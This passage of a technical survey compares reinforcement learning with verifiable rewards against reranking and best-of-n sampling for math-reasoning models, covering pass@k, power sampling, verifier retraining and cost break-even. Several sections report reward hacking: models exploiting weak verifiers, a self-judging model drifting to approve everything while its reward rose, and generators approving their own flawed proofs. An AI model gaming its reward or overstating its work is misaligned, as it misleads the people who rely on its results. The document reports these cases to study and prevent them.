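A theoretical argument also suggests that some loss is hard to avoid. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats a model as spreading its probability over strategies that many problems share. (RLVR is RL with "verifiable rewards", here a final-answer check.) If different problems need different strategies, favouring one takes probability from the others. The paper proves that when strategies specialise in this way, every update that raises pass@1 lowers success on some problem. The curves are guaranteed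 to cross only if the loss reaches the hardest problems, so the theorem is compatible with the two 7B models above.

Other kinds of training do not necessarily have this drawback. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and separately with SFT, then sampled up to 4,096 times on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the original near k = 200 and stayed behind, while the SFT model led throughout.

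### Sharpening a model without training it

If RL mostly makes likely solutions likelier, a developer could try to do the same at sampling time. Power sampling draws a whole solution y to a problem x with probability proportional to

p(y | x)^α, with α > 1.

With α = 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no verifier, reward or training.

A low temperature also favours likely text, but it works one token at a time. Suppose a model opens with step A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with step B 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation. With α = 2, the matching low temperature picks A with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Power sampling squares the probabilities of whole solutions, which gives 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 for A and 0.4² = 0.16 for B, so it picks A only 18% of the time.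 It therefore favours openings that lead to a few high-probability continuations.

Exact power sampling would require summing over every possible continuation. Karan and Du, who proposed the method for language-model reasoning in 2025, approximated it by repeatedly rewriting part of a solution and accepting or rejecting the change. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) reports that this requires about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. It presents a version that estimates the value of each candidate token from a few trial continuations and is more than ten times faster than Karan and Du's. In several settings, this version matched or beat what the paper calls one-shot GRPO.

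*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates several solutions in parallel, regularly dropping those with low weight and copying those with high weight. The table gives single-answer accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B with α = 4, and the delay on MATH-500 relative to ordinary sampling.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | HumanEval (code) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 | 1× |
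| Low temperature | 62.8 | 77.0 | 72.0 | 1.2× |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 70.6 | 84.5 | 76.2 | 28.3× |
| Ji and colleagues' sampler | 70.8 | 82.5 | 75.6 | 2.5–3.5× |
| Power-SMC | 71.5 | 84.8 | 78.1 | 1.6× |

These are large gains for a method without training, but low temperature alone accounts for 13.0 points of Power-SMC's 21.7-point gain on MATH-500. The method also uses more computation than its short delay suggests, because the hardware processes several solutions at once. Azizi and colleagues report that pass@k kept rising with more samples under their method but stopped rising for RL models.

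Power sampling relies on the model's own probabilities, so if a wrong solution is more likely than the right one, sharpening makes the error more frequent. A good verifier could still pick out the right solution. Power sampling also needs token probabilities, which a company's interface may not provide.

### A few decisions the original model would not make

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the sharpening explanation on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, then compared the trained model with the base model on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using 16 samples per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

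Power sampling did not reproduce this gain. On AIME 2024 it scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 16.7% for greedy decoding. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.8%, about the same as greedy decoding at 13.3%. A variant that rewrote only selected positions scored 9.8% across all 120 problems. Length was part of the problem, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy only from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. Power sampling might do better with a different setup or a longer length limit, but sharpening alone did not explain RL's gains in this test.

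The researchers then had the original model write each solution, comparing its top choice for every token with the RL model's. When the two matched, the original model sampled the token as usual; otherwise, the researchers inserted the RL model's choice. These insertions made up about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% interval 77% to 109%).

Each borrowed token affects everything generated after it, so borrowing 4% of tokens can change a whole solution. The combined system's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL model's 6,504 and almost twice the original model's 3,248. The original model could evidently carry out much of the reasoning once the RL model had supplied certain tokens.

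The first borrowed word was always "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Forcing only that word on the original model raised pass@1 to 13.2% and accounted for 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added 5.2 points. When the system used the original model's top choice at those positions instead, pass@1 reached only 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from the RL model's choices.

Those choices were hard to imitate with simple rules. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the original model, but forcing "Wait" at predetermined kinds of positions cut pass@1 to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. RL may have taught the model when to check its work, a skill that inserting more checks everywhere does not reproduce.

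Zhang and colleagues also did a separate run for the pass@k test, with 256 to 512 samples per problem, so the values at small k differ slightly from those above.

| Samples | Original model | RL model | Original with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

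The RL model's lead disappeared only at 256 samples. At that point, the combined system led the RL model by 6.1 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the original model was almost as large, but that interval just included zero. Randomly choosing one of the two models to write each whole response, with the RL model chosen most of the time, gave only 61.5%. Most of RL's accuracy gain therefore did not depend on losing variety. However, the combined system takes a lot of compute to deploy because both models have to run at every token.

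In the main run, the original model's pass@16 was 30.0% and the RL model's pass@1 was 19.3%, so with a perfect selector, 16 samples from the original model would beat one from the RL model. To match the RL model's score, a real selector would have to pick a correct solution on 64% of the problems where at least one of the 16 samples is correct. Majority voting over the original model's 16 samples fell short of this, scoring 16.7% averaged over the four competition years. The same vote over the RL model's samples scored 25.8%.

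### Evidence that RL can teach something new

A model's pass@256 can fall even when it has improved on some problems, because losses on others can outweigh those gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary RL makes this likely. A small rise in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. For k = 256, that factor is about 200 at p = 0.001 and practically zero at p = 1/8. So if even one of eight training samples is correct, further training on the problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of the model's solutions.

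Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs and tested it on two harder benchmarks. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it later became unable to solve a larger number that the original had solved.

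When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight sampled solutions were wrong, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing when every sample is wrong, but this version gave each wrong solution a negative reward, so the model learned only what to avoid. This is weaker evidence of new reasoning than it first appears, because pushing probability away from common mistakes can also uncover solutions that the original model produced very rarely.

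A softer version, which gives most weight to unsolved problems, gave up some single-answer accuracy to keep coverage. On MATH-500 it scored 75.6% at pass@1 and 96.6% at pass@256, compared with 77.5% and 93.0% for GRPO and 64.5% and 96.2% for the original model. Chen and colleagues found that stopping after five passes also preserved much of the coverage.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger expansion. In each of three rounds, the researchers used 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on teacher-written solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points compared with the original models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained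 models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the original models had failed in all 256 attempts, but no longer solved 38 that the original models had solved.

The teacher's solutions bring in outside information, so RL alone did not produce this gain. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 20.3% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. If a token limit or a strict answer format caused many of the original failures, the models may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems.

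Du and colleagues show how much of an RL gain can come from learning the answer format. A short RL run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to follow a set format, but much less when a correct answer in any format counted. Continuing for 2,000 steps raised accuracy with any format accepted from 30.0% to 40.8%. Longer training therefore improved the reasoning itself, but this comparison does not show whether the original model would have found the same solutions with more samples.

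### What the result means for the choice

The useful comparison is between the k at which the curves cross and the number of samples the finished system will draw. If the curves cross at 200 and the system will draw eight samples, the RL model has higher coverage at every sample count the developer would use. If they cross at 15 and the system will draw 100, the original model has higher coverage, and the developer should try reranking its samples before training with RL.

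In that second case, the better choice depends on the selector. Dividing the RL model's pass@1 by the original model's pass@n gives the selection accuracy that reranking needs to match one answer from the RL model. If the available verifier is less accurate than this on held-out problems, RL is better even though the original model has higher coverage. If a program can check each answer, a drop in pass@k at large k means fewer problems solved, so an earlier RL checkpoint may be a better choice than the final one.

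If the curves do not cross within the planned number of samples, they give no reason to avoid RL, and the developer can choose based on cost or use both methods. If neither model solves many more problems with 256 samples than with one, more sampling will not help much, and ordinary RL has few correct solutions to reinforce. Training on solutions from a stronger teacher is then more promising, as in the curriculum experiment.

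Power sampling is worth trying before any training if the developer has access to token probabilities but no good verifier. The developer should compare it with low-temperature and greedy decoding on their own problems, because greedy decoding did as well or better on AIME with far less computation.

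## Reranking a model that has already had reinforcement learning

The gains from RL and reranking add up only to the extent that the two methods fix different mistakes. They mostly fixed the same ones in the 2022 DeepMind experiment on GSM8K, where RL took just 2.1 points off the error of a fine-tuned model that already used reranking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried the combination again in *Math-Shepherd*, on an easy and a hard benchmark. They found that the combined gains were smaller than the sum of the separate ones, and that after RL, picking the solution the verifier scored highest could be worse than taking a majority vote.

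### The Math-Shepherd experiment

The *Math-Shepherd* verifier scores individual steps but needs no human labels. To label a step, a second model continued the solution from there eight times, and the step counted as good if at least one continuation reached the known answer. The researchers also labelled 160 steps by hand. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four continuations per step, the rule agreed with their labels 86% of the time. More continuations made the rule less accurate. If a model recovers from a bad step on 10% of tries, the rule mislabels that step as good 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight.

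The generator was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on an enlarged set of math problems and solutions. The researchers trained it further with PPO, using the verifier's score as a reward after every step. Greedy accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for PPO with an outcome verifier and 79.0% for fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions. The researchers then drew 256 samples per problem from the models before and after RL. The table gives accuracy in percent.

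| Choice among 256 samples | GSM8K, SFT | GSM8K, after RL | MATH500, SFT | MATH500, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.9 | 87.4 | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| Outcome verifier, top score | 86.2 | 87.6 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| Outcome verifier, weighted vote | 86.6 | 89.0 | 38.0 | 43.1 |
| Process verifier, top score | 87.1 | 88.4 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Process verifier, weighted vote | 86.3 | 89.1 | 38.3 | 43.5 |

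On GSM8K, RL alone added 6.2 points and reranking by top score alone added 9.2. Together they added 10.5 points, less than the 15.4-point sum of their separate gains. With score-weighted voting instead of top-score selection, the combined gain was 11.2. Adding RL to a system that already returned the top-scoring solution added 1.3 points.

RL added more on MATH500, with gains of 3.8 points under the top-score rule and 5.2 under weighted voting. This fits the earlier expectation that RL's gains persist under reranking when problems are hard. It is unknown how the gains from RL and reranking combine on MATH, because the greedy scores (28.6% before RL and 33.0% after) come from the full MATH test set and the reranked scores come from 500 problems. The paper still compares results across the two sets, noting that RL added 7.2 points under majority voting and only 4.4 under greedy decoding. With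 500 problems, the 7.2-point gain has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference is weak evidence that the methods strengthen each other.

### Why the verifier fell behind the vote

Before RL, the process verifier's top choice beat majority voting on MATH500 by 2.2 points. After RL, it trailed by 1.2 points, at 41.1% against 42.3%. This six-problem difference could be chance, but both verifiers' leads over majority voting shrank on both benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to chance. Weighted voting still beat majority voting after RL, by 1.7 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH500, so the verifier scores were still somewhat useful.

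The researchers suspect that the verifier was too weak to score the improved model's answers well. In their tests with models of different sizes, using a small verifier to score a larger generator's answers also did worse than majority voting.

I would add a cause that does not depend on the verifier's size.

Training a model against a verifier makes that verifier less useful for reranking the model's samples. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, RL pushed to its limit leaves the model right on 66% of its samples. The verifier now accepts every sample, so reranking with it doesn't improve accuracy. Majority voting is almost always right with enough samples, because about two thirds of them agree on the correct answer. Reranking with a second verifier that has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes would raise accuracy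 from 66% to 90%. Real training stops well short of this limit, but it still reduces the benefit of reranking whenever the same model is used for both the reward and the reranking.

A mismatch in training data probably contributed too. The *Math-Shepherd* verifier had learned from solutions by separately trained models, so its training data did not match this generator's solutions even before RL.

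Stronger models show a similar pattern. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an existing 72-billion-parameter process verifier to rerank solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models with extensive RL. For each model, reranking 64 samples with the verifier was exactly as accurate as majority voting on all three competitions tested. On AIME 2025, both methods scored 76.7%, although 93.3% of the problems had at least one correct sample.

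Feng and colleagues then had each model score its own solutions. On some of the competitions, each of which has few problems, this solved one or two more problems than majority voting. On hard problems, the models approved far too many wrong solutions. QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions to one problem, and only 2 of them were correct. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 of its solutions to the same problem, of which 10 were correct.

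### Retraining the verifier on new samples

*DeepSeekMath* retrains a verifier on the improved model's solutions, mixing in 10% of the older data so that the verifier retains what it learned before. *DeepSeekMath* then makes the current model the new reference for the KL penalty and resumes RL.

Several experiments support updating the verifier. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier lowered the generator's results on all five benchmarks, and the frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator changed. Singh and colleagues, whose V1 system compares solutions in pairs, found that a judge trained on the model's current samples did better on every benchmark than one trained on samples drawn before training began. In *RL Tango* (2025), which trains the generator and verifier alternately, the verifier kept improving throughout training.

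Retraining doesn't always require new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the old ones but gives more weight to responses that the current model is more likely to produce than the original was. A response that has become three times as likely counts three times as much. Periodically retraining this way improved results on summarisation and chat. It can't help with kinds of mistake that are missing from the old data, which is a serious limit if RL has led the model to produce new kinds of wrong answer that the verifier scores highly.

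The source of the labels matters more than their age. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested image-generation models with a verifier that labelled its own retraining data. After each of five rounds of RL, the researchers retrained the verifier on new samples and then froze it again. Its agreement with outside judges recovered briefly each time, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds because retraining on its own labels reinforced its mistakes.

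The danger is greater when the same weights both write solutions and supply the reward, because the model can then raise its reward by judging more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a training run in which the model drifted towards approving everything. By step 400, its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, had dropped from 73.9% to 55.1% while the measured reward improved.

Labels made without reference answers can still work if they come from a source other than the verifier's verdict. *CoVerRL* (2026) treats the majority answer among the model's samples as provisionally correct and trains the verifier to distinguish it from minority answers. The verifier then filters out majority answers that look wrong. Filtering produced more accurate labels than majority voting alone, and the verifier improved during training.

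### One model that solves and judges

RL with a final-answer check already produces a stream of labelled solutions from the current model, which most developers use only for the RL update. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, used them a second time, to train the same model as a verifier. Their method, RL^V, shows the model a problem and one of its sampled solutions, asks whether the solution is correct, and trains it to answer "Yes" or "No". The combined objective is

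J(θ) = J_RL(θ) + λ · J_Verify(θ),

where J_Verify is the average log-probability of the right verdict over equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and λ sets its weight. At test time the probability of "Yes" serves as the score for reranking or weighted voting.

This design avoids both problems with retraining. The verifier's data are always current, and the labels come from the answer check. The model's verdicts are never used as the reward, so training does not encourage it to approve bad solutions.

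Sareen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH. With 512 samples per problem on MATH500, RL^V was 4% more accurate than ordinary RL, and it needed up to 32 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. On physics questions from GPQA, which were unlike the training problems, it was over 10% more accurate. The paper's abstract reports a much larger gain on MATH, over 20%.

The baseline was an ordinary RL model that judged its own solutions without being trained to verify them. Such models were about 50% accurate on a balanced set of right and wrong solutions, which is no better than chance. The experiments therefore show that some verifier training is better than none. A separate verifier trained on data from the same run was about as accurate as the jointly trained one, so the main advantage of RL^V is that the developer runs only one model.

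Joint training can also make the model worse at solving problems. Under GRPO, raising λ improved the model's accuracy as a judge from about 50% to 80% but cut its accuracy on single answers from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average of the others in its group, single-answer accuracy was highest at λ = 1, where the model was also a good judge. A developer using GRPO would have to tune λ carefully or train the verifier separately.

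One of their tests is relevant to whether the gains from RL and reranking add up. RL had raised single-sample accuracy from 34.1% to 58.6%. The researchers then used the trained verifier to choose among solutions from the model as it was before RL. With many samples and weighted voting, this earlier model came close to the RL-trained one, so a good verifier recovered most of the 24.5-point gain. The verifier had learned only from the RL-trained model's solutions, which suggests that a verifier can transfer to an earlier model better than *Math-Shepherd*'s transferred to a later one.

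### Training for the answer the system will return

For a system that will rerank its samples, *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* trains the model to maximise

J(π) = E[R(x, ŷ)], where ŷ = argmax over y₁, …, y_N of V(x, yᵢ).

The model π generates the N solutions, the verifier V selects one, and R is the true reward. The model can score well by producing varied attempts, as long as the verifier selects a good one. It also learns to avoid solutions that the verifier overrates, because it gets no reward when the verifier selects one of those.

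With a perfect verifier, the objective becomes average pass@N, so each problem's ordinary gradient is multiplied by the weight described earlier, N(1 − p)^(N − 1). For N = 8, that weight is 7.5 on a problem the model solves in 1% of tries, 0.66 at 30% and less than one in a million at 90%. Training for pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

The Google researchers tested these objectives with Gemma 2B on MATH. Training with the learned verifier as the selector raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%, and accuracy with one sample from 22% to 26%. Reranking added about 4.8 points both before and after training, so here the gains from reranking and training were additive. Both gains were small, though, and the verifier was poor. Ordinary RL with the verifier's score as the reward did badly, probably because the model learned to exploit the verifier.

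Training for pass@32 raised coverage from 60.0% to 67.0%, while ordinary RL slightly lowered it. On HumanEval, where tests can select a correct program, training for pass@16 raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, and ordinary RL lowered it to 59.8%. But when the learned verifier selected the answer, the models trained with true correctness as the selector gained much less than the model trained with that verifier. It is therefore better to train with the selector that the finished system will use.

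Training a model to get at least one of several answers right can make its single answers less accurate. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs. On average, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. Both changes were well outside the margin of error. The experiment did not include a comparison run with ordinary RL, so it does not show how much of the rise in pass@8 ordinary RL would also have produced.

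The fall is surprising at first, because on any one problem, raising pass@1 and raising pass@8 call for exactly the same update. The conflict arises between problems, which share the model's weights. An update that helps with a hard problem may make the model slightly worse at many easy ones, and the pass@8 objective gives the hard problem far more weight. Barakat and colleagues prove that the two objectives pull in opposite directions when

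E[w(x) · a(x)] < 0.

Here w(x) is the problem's weight in the pass@k gradient, and a(x) measures whether an update on that problem also improves average pass@1. In their training runs, the pass@k and pass@1 gradients began almost unrelated and became increasingly opposed. If single answers also matter, for example as a fallback when the system is busy, the developer should track pass@1 during pass@k training and prefer a smaller k.

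Training can also turn the gains from sampling into better single answers. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) fine-tuned models only on problems that the models failed with greedy decoding but solved within eight samples. On LogiQA 2.0, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50.3% to 62.6%, while training on the same number of randomly chosen solved problems raised it to 60.3%. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.3 points, as the problems it failed with greedy decoding but solved with sampling made up only about 2% of the test set. Reranking and this kind of training both help little when sampling finds few new solutions.

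Wu and Raghunathan trained a generator in the same loop in which it would later be used. The generator wrote a solution, received feedback from a frozen verifier and revised its work. The reward was for a correct final answer, so the generator could not increase it merely by getting the verifier's approval. Although ordinary RL had stopped improving this generator, the share of problems it solved after the last revision rose by about a third relative to its earlier score. Its first attempts, made without feedback, showed a relative improvement of about 30%.

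### DeepSeekMath-V2: one verifier for reward and selection

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier for proofs in ordinary language, which DeepSeek used in both training and selection. Experts scored sampled proofs as 1 for rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal flaws, and the verifier learned through RL to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score. It could have earned full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward.

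The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. Its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment),

provided the format is right. A flawed proof that scores 0 can still earn 0.24 if the generator describes its flaws accurately, but earns nothing if the generator claims that it is perfect. This matters because the generator had tended to approve its own proofs even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes.

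As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and DeepSeek retrained the verifier on new proofs. To label each proof, the team ran the verifier many times, then ran repeated checks to confirm or reject each reported flaw. They gave the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labels entirely.

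This resembles the self-labelling that failed for image generators, with two differences. DeepSeek spent far more computation on each label than on a single verdict, and confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. It also compared the automatic labels with expert judgments and reports good agreement, but gives no figure. These precautions probably explain why the method worked, but no experiment tests this by removing them one at a time.

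For the hardest contest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight analyses, preferring those that reported flaws. It used these pairs to write 512 revised proofs, and repeated the cycle until one proof passed all 64 analyses, up to a limit of 16 cycles. Human experts then graded the top-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

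These results show that RL and selection can perform very well together, but not how much each contributed. The search includes revision as well as reranking, and Shao and colleagues do not report results from the same search using the model before RL. They describe a system for contests, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's public services sample and select this way.

General-purpose judges can also be used for both reranking and training, though the reported gains in training are smaller. Kwok and colleagues added their reranking score to the ordinary reward when training Qwen3-8B on MATH with GRPO. The added score lets the model learn even when every solution in a group is wrong. Without it, training needed about 1.1 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, so the benefit is modest given that a judge has to run on every solution.

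### Combining the methods in practice

The experiments suggest doing the work in this order, with a check at each stage.

1. Before RL, take the measurements recommended earlier for estimating its gain, and add majority voting. If reranked accuracy is already close to coverage, RL must produce correct solutions to new problems to help much.
2. Decide how the finished system will answer, and choose the training objective accordingly. Ordinary RL suits single answers. Training for pass@k suits many samples with a program that can check them, and training for best-of-n suits many samples with a learned verifier.
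3. Use a final-answer check as the reward where one exists, and save the labelled samples for training the verifier. Where the reward has to come from a learned verifier, measure progress with labels or judges that play no part in training. Choudhury found that the household agent's true success rate peaked and then fell while the verifier's reward kept rising. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against a weak judge peaked at step 200, while one trained against a stronger judge was still improving at the end.
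4. After RL, test the old verifier on the new model's samples. If it no longer beats majority voting, retrain it on those samples with independent labels and keep some of the old data. Then compare top-score selection with weighted voting again, since RL reversed their order on GSM8K in *Math-Shepherd*.
5. Rerank both the SFT model and the RL model with the retrained verifier, using the same number of samples. Otherwise an improvement in the verifier will look like a gain from RL. Compare single answers as well, and confirm the chosen combination on problems that played no part in any of these decisions.

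## Choosing by cost, delay and number of questions

RL training is a one-off cost, while reranking adds a cost for every question, so which is cheaper depends on how many questions the system will answer.

### When training pays for itself

Let C be the cost of training, s the cost of one sample from the original model, v the cost of one verifier score, and s′ the cost of one answer from the RL-trained model. For M questions, reranking n samples per question costs M · n(s + v) and RL costs C + M · s′. RL becomes cheaper once M exceeds

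C / (n(s + v) − s′).

For example, suppose costs are measured in samples, so s = 1. Training costs 2.4 million samples, the reranker uses n = 16, a score costs v = 0.1, and an answer from the trained model costs s′ = 2. Reranking then costs 17.6 per question and RL costs 2, so RL recovers its training cost after 2,400,000 / 15.6, or about 154,000 questions. This break-even point is sensitive to n and s′.

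| Samples reranked | Cost of an RL answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 154,000 questions |
| 16 | 10 | 316,000 questions |
| 4 | 2 | 1,000,000 questions |
| 4 | 5 | never |

The assumed training cost is realistic for a mid-sized model. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates that replicating one RL recipe on a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $10,000 at a low rental price. At the paper's price of half a cent per problem, $10,000 would pay for 2 million answers from the trained model. The paper also notes that hosting one's own model has fixed costs, which the formula leaves out.

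C varies widely between recipes. *sGPO* (2026) first samples the model to estimate how hard each training problem is, then avoids training on uninformative ones. It reached the same accuracy as a standard method with 8.9 exaFLOPs instead of 22.3. The same saving would lower the break-even in the example to about 61,000 questions. Long answers raise C. According to *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), one RL step with answers of about 100,000 tokens takes around four hours on 256 GPUs. Twenty such steps would use as many GPU-hours as the whole 32-billion-parameter replication.

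### Unequal accuracy

The formula only makes sense if both systems are equally accurate, so n should be the smallest number of samples with which reranking matches one answer from the RL model. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) calls this number the exchange rate and measured it for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds of GPU time per prompt and one RL image took 1.75 seconds, so it would take about 134,000 prompts to recover each 1,000 GPU-hours of training.

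However, people judged only 70.4% of the best-of-16 images correct, compared with 75.9% of the RL images. Nearly all of the gap came from the one-fifth of prompts that specified positions, such as one object to the left of another, where RL led by 37 percentage points. On the other prompts, best-of-16 was about level with RL, and a perfect selector needed only about four images to match it. If a real selector could do the same with four, the break-even point would rise to about 665,000 prompts. For prompts that specify positions, there may be no break-even point, since even best-of-32 was far behind RL.

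Some language tasks have the same problem. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), RL improved a model's recall of facts, while majority voting over 8 to 64 samples had no meaningful effect.

When accuracy differs, the developer has to put a price on it. Let u be the value of one more correct answer, and let d be the RL system's lead in accuracy, which may be negative. RL then pays off after

C / (n(s + v) − s′ + u · d)

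questions. In the example, suppose the RL model is 5 points less accurate than the reranker and a correct answer is worth 100 samples. The break-even rises from 154,000 to 226,000 questions. If a correct answer is worth more than 312 samples, RL never pays off.

### Longer answers and falling prices

An answer from the RL model often costs more than a sample from the original model because it is longer. The RL model that Zhang and colleagues trained wrote about twice as many tokens per AIME problem as its base model. *When2Think* (2026) compared models of the same size and found that those trained with RL used more tokens than those trained only with SFT, for modest gains in accuracy. The paper attributes this to SFT teaching models to imitate concise solutions, while a reward for correct answers doesn't limit length.

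Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most of the benefit of RL in commercial models comes from longer reasoning. In one comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model's chains of thought were about 30 times longer. At that length, best-of-16 from the original model would use less compute than the reasoning model for any number of questions, though it might be much less accurate. Ord also estimates from OpenAI's published charts that matching the improvement from 100 times more compute per answer takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

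In a reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI agrees that RL gains come largely with longer outputs but considers the 10,000-fold figure weakly supported, because it rests on slopes read from a few points and better RL recipes can have much steeper slopes. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

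Falling prices make an early training run harder to justify, because they shrink the later savings. At 100,000 questions a year and constant prices, the example's training run pays for itself in about 18 months. If all prices per answer drop fivefold at the end of each year, the run never pays for itself, because the total savings are worth at most 1.95 million samples at the original price. Prices are falling partly because of newer models, so a developer who wants the lower prices may have to replace the trained model.

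### Waiting time

The 16 samples can run in parallel, so reranking does not take 16 times as long as a single answer. The user waits for the slowest sample and then for the scoring. If each sample independently has a 10% chance of taking more than a minute, at least one of the 16 will do so 81% of the time. RL removes the wait for the slowest sample, but the user may wait just as long if RL doubles the typical answer's length.

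A system can set a deadline and rank only the samples that have finished. This limits the wait but favours short solutions, so the developer should measure accuracy with the deadline applied.

When a long delay is acceptable, one long attempt can be better than many short ones. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), a single attempt of 256,000 tokens, made with the paper's method for extended reasoning, was significantly more accurate than a majority vote over 16 attempts of 16,000 tokens each. Both used the same total number of tokens, but the single attempt had to produce all of them in sequence.

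Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose a compromise with at most two batches. After the first batch, the system knows the best score so far and how long the batch took. If the best answer outscores a share u of the model's possible answers, N more samples raise that share on average by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N + 1)/(N + 1).

Eight more samples give an expected gain of 0.39 if u is 0.5, but only 0.03 if u is 0.9. The system draws a second batch only if the gain outweighs the price of the extra samples and the expected wait. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took.

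In simulations that weighted delay heavily, this rule matched best-of-40 at 28.2% lower combined cost when a batch's delay was proportional to its size. A rule that ignored the measured time saved 9.9%. The first rule saved 2.6% when half of the delay depended on batch size, and nothing when none of it did. The scores measured preference, not correctness, and the researchers did not test the rule on a live server.

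### Giving each question its own number of samples

If a program can check answers at deployment, the simplest way to adapt n is to stop sampling at the first correct answer. With a limit of 16, this takes an average of 1.1 samples for a problem with a 90% success rate, 3.3 at 30% and 14.9 at 1%. For an equal mix of the three, the average is 6.4 samples instead of 16, which raises the break-even in the illustration from 154,000 to about 473,000 questions. However, drawing samples one at a time lengthens the wait.

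When a fixed budget has to cover many questions, giving the most samples to the hardest ones can waste them. After k attempts at a problem with success rate p, planning one more raises the expected number of solved problems by

p(1 − p)^k.

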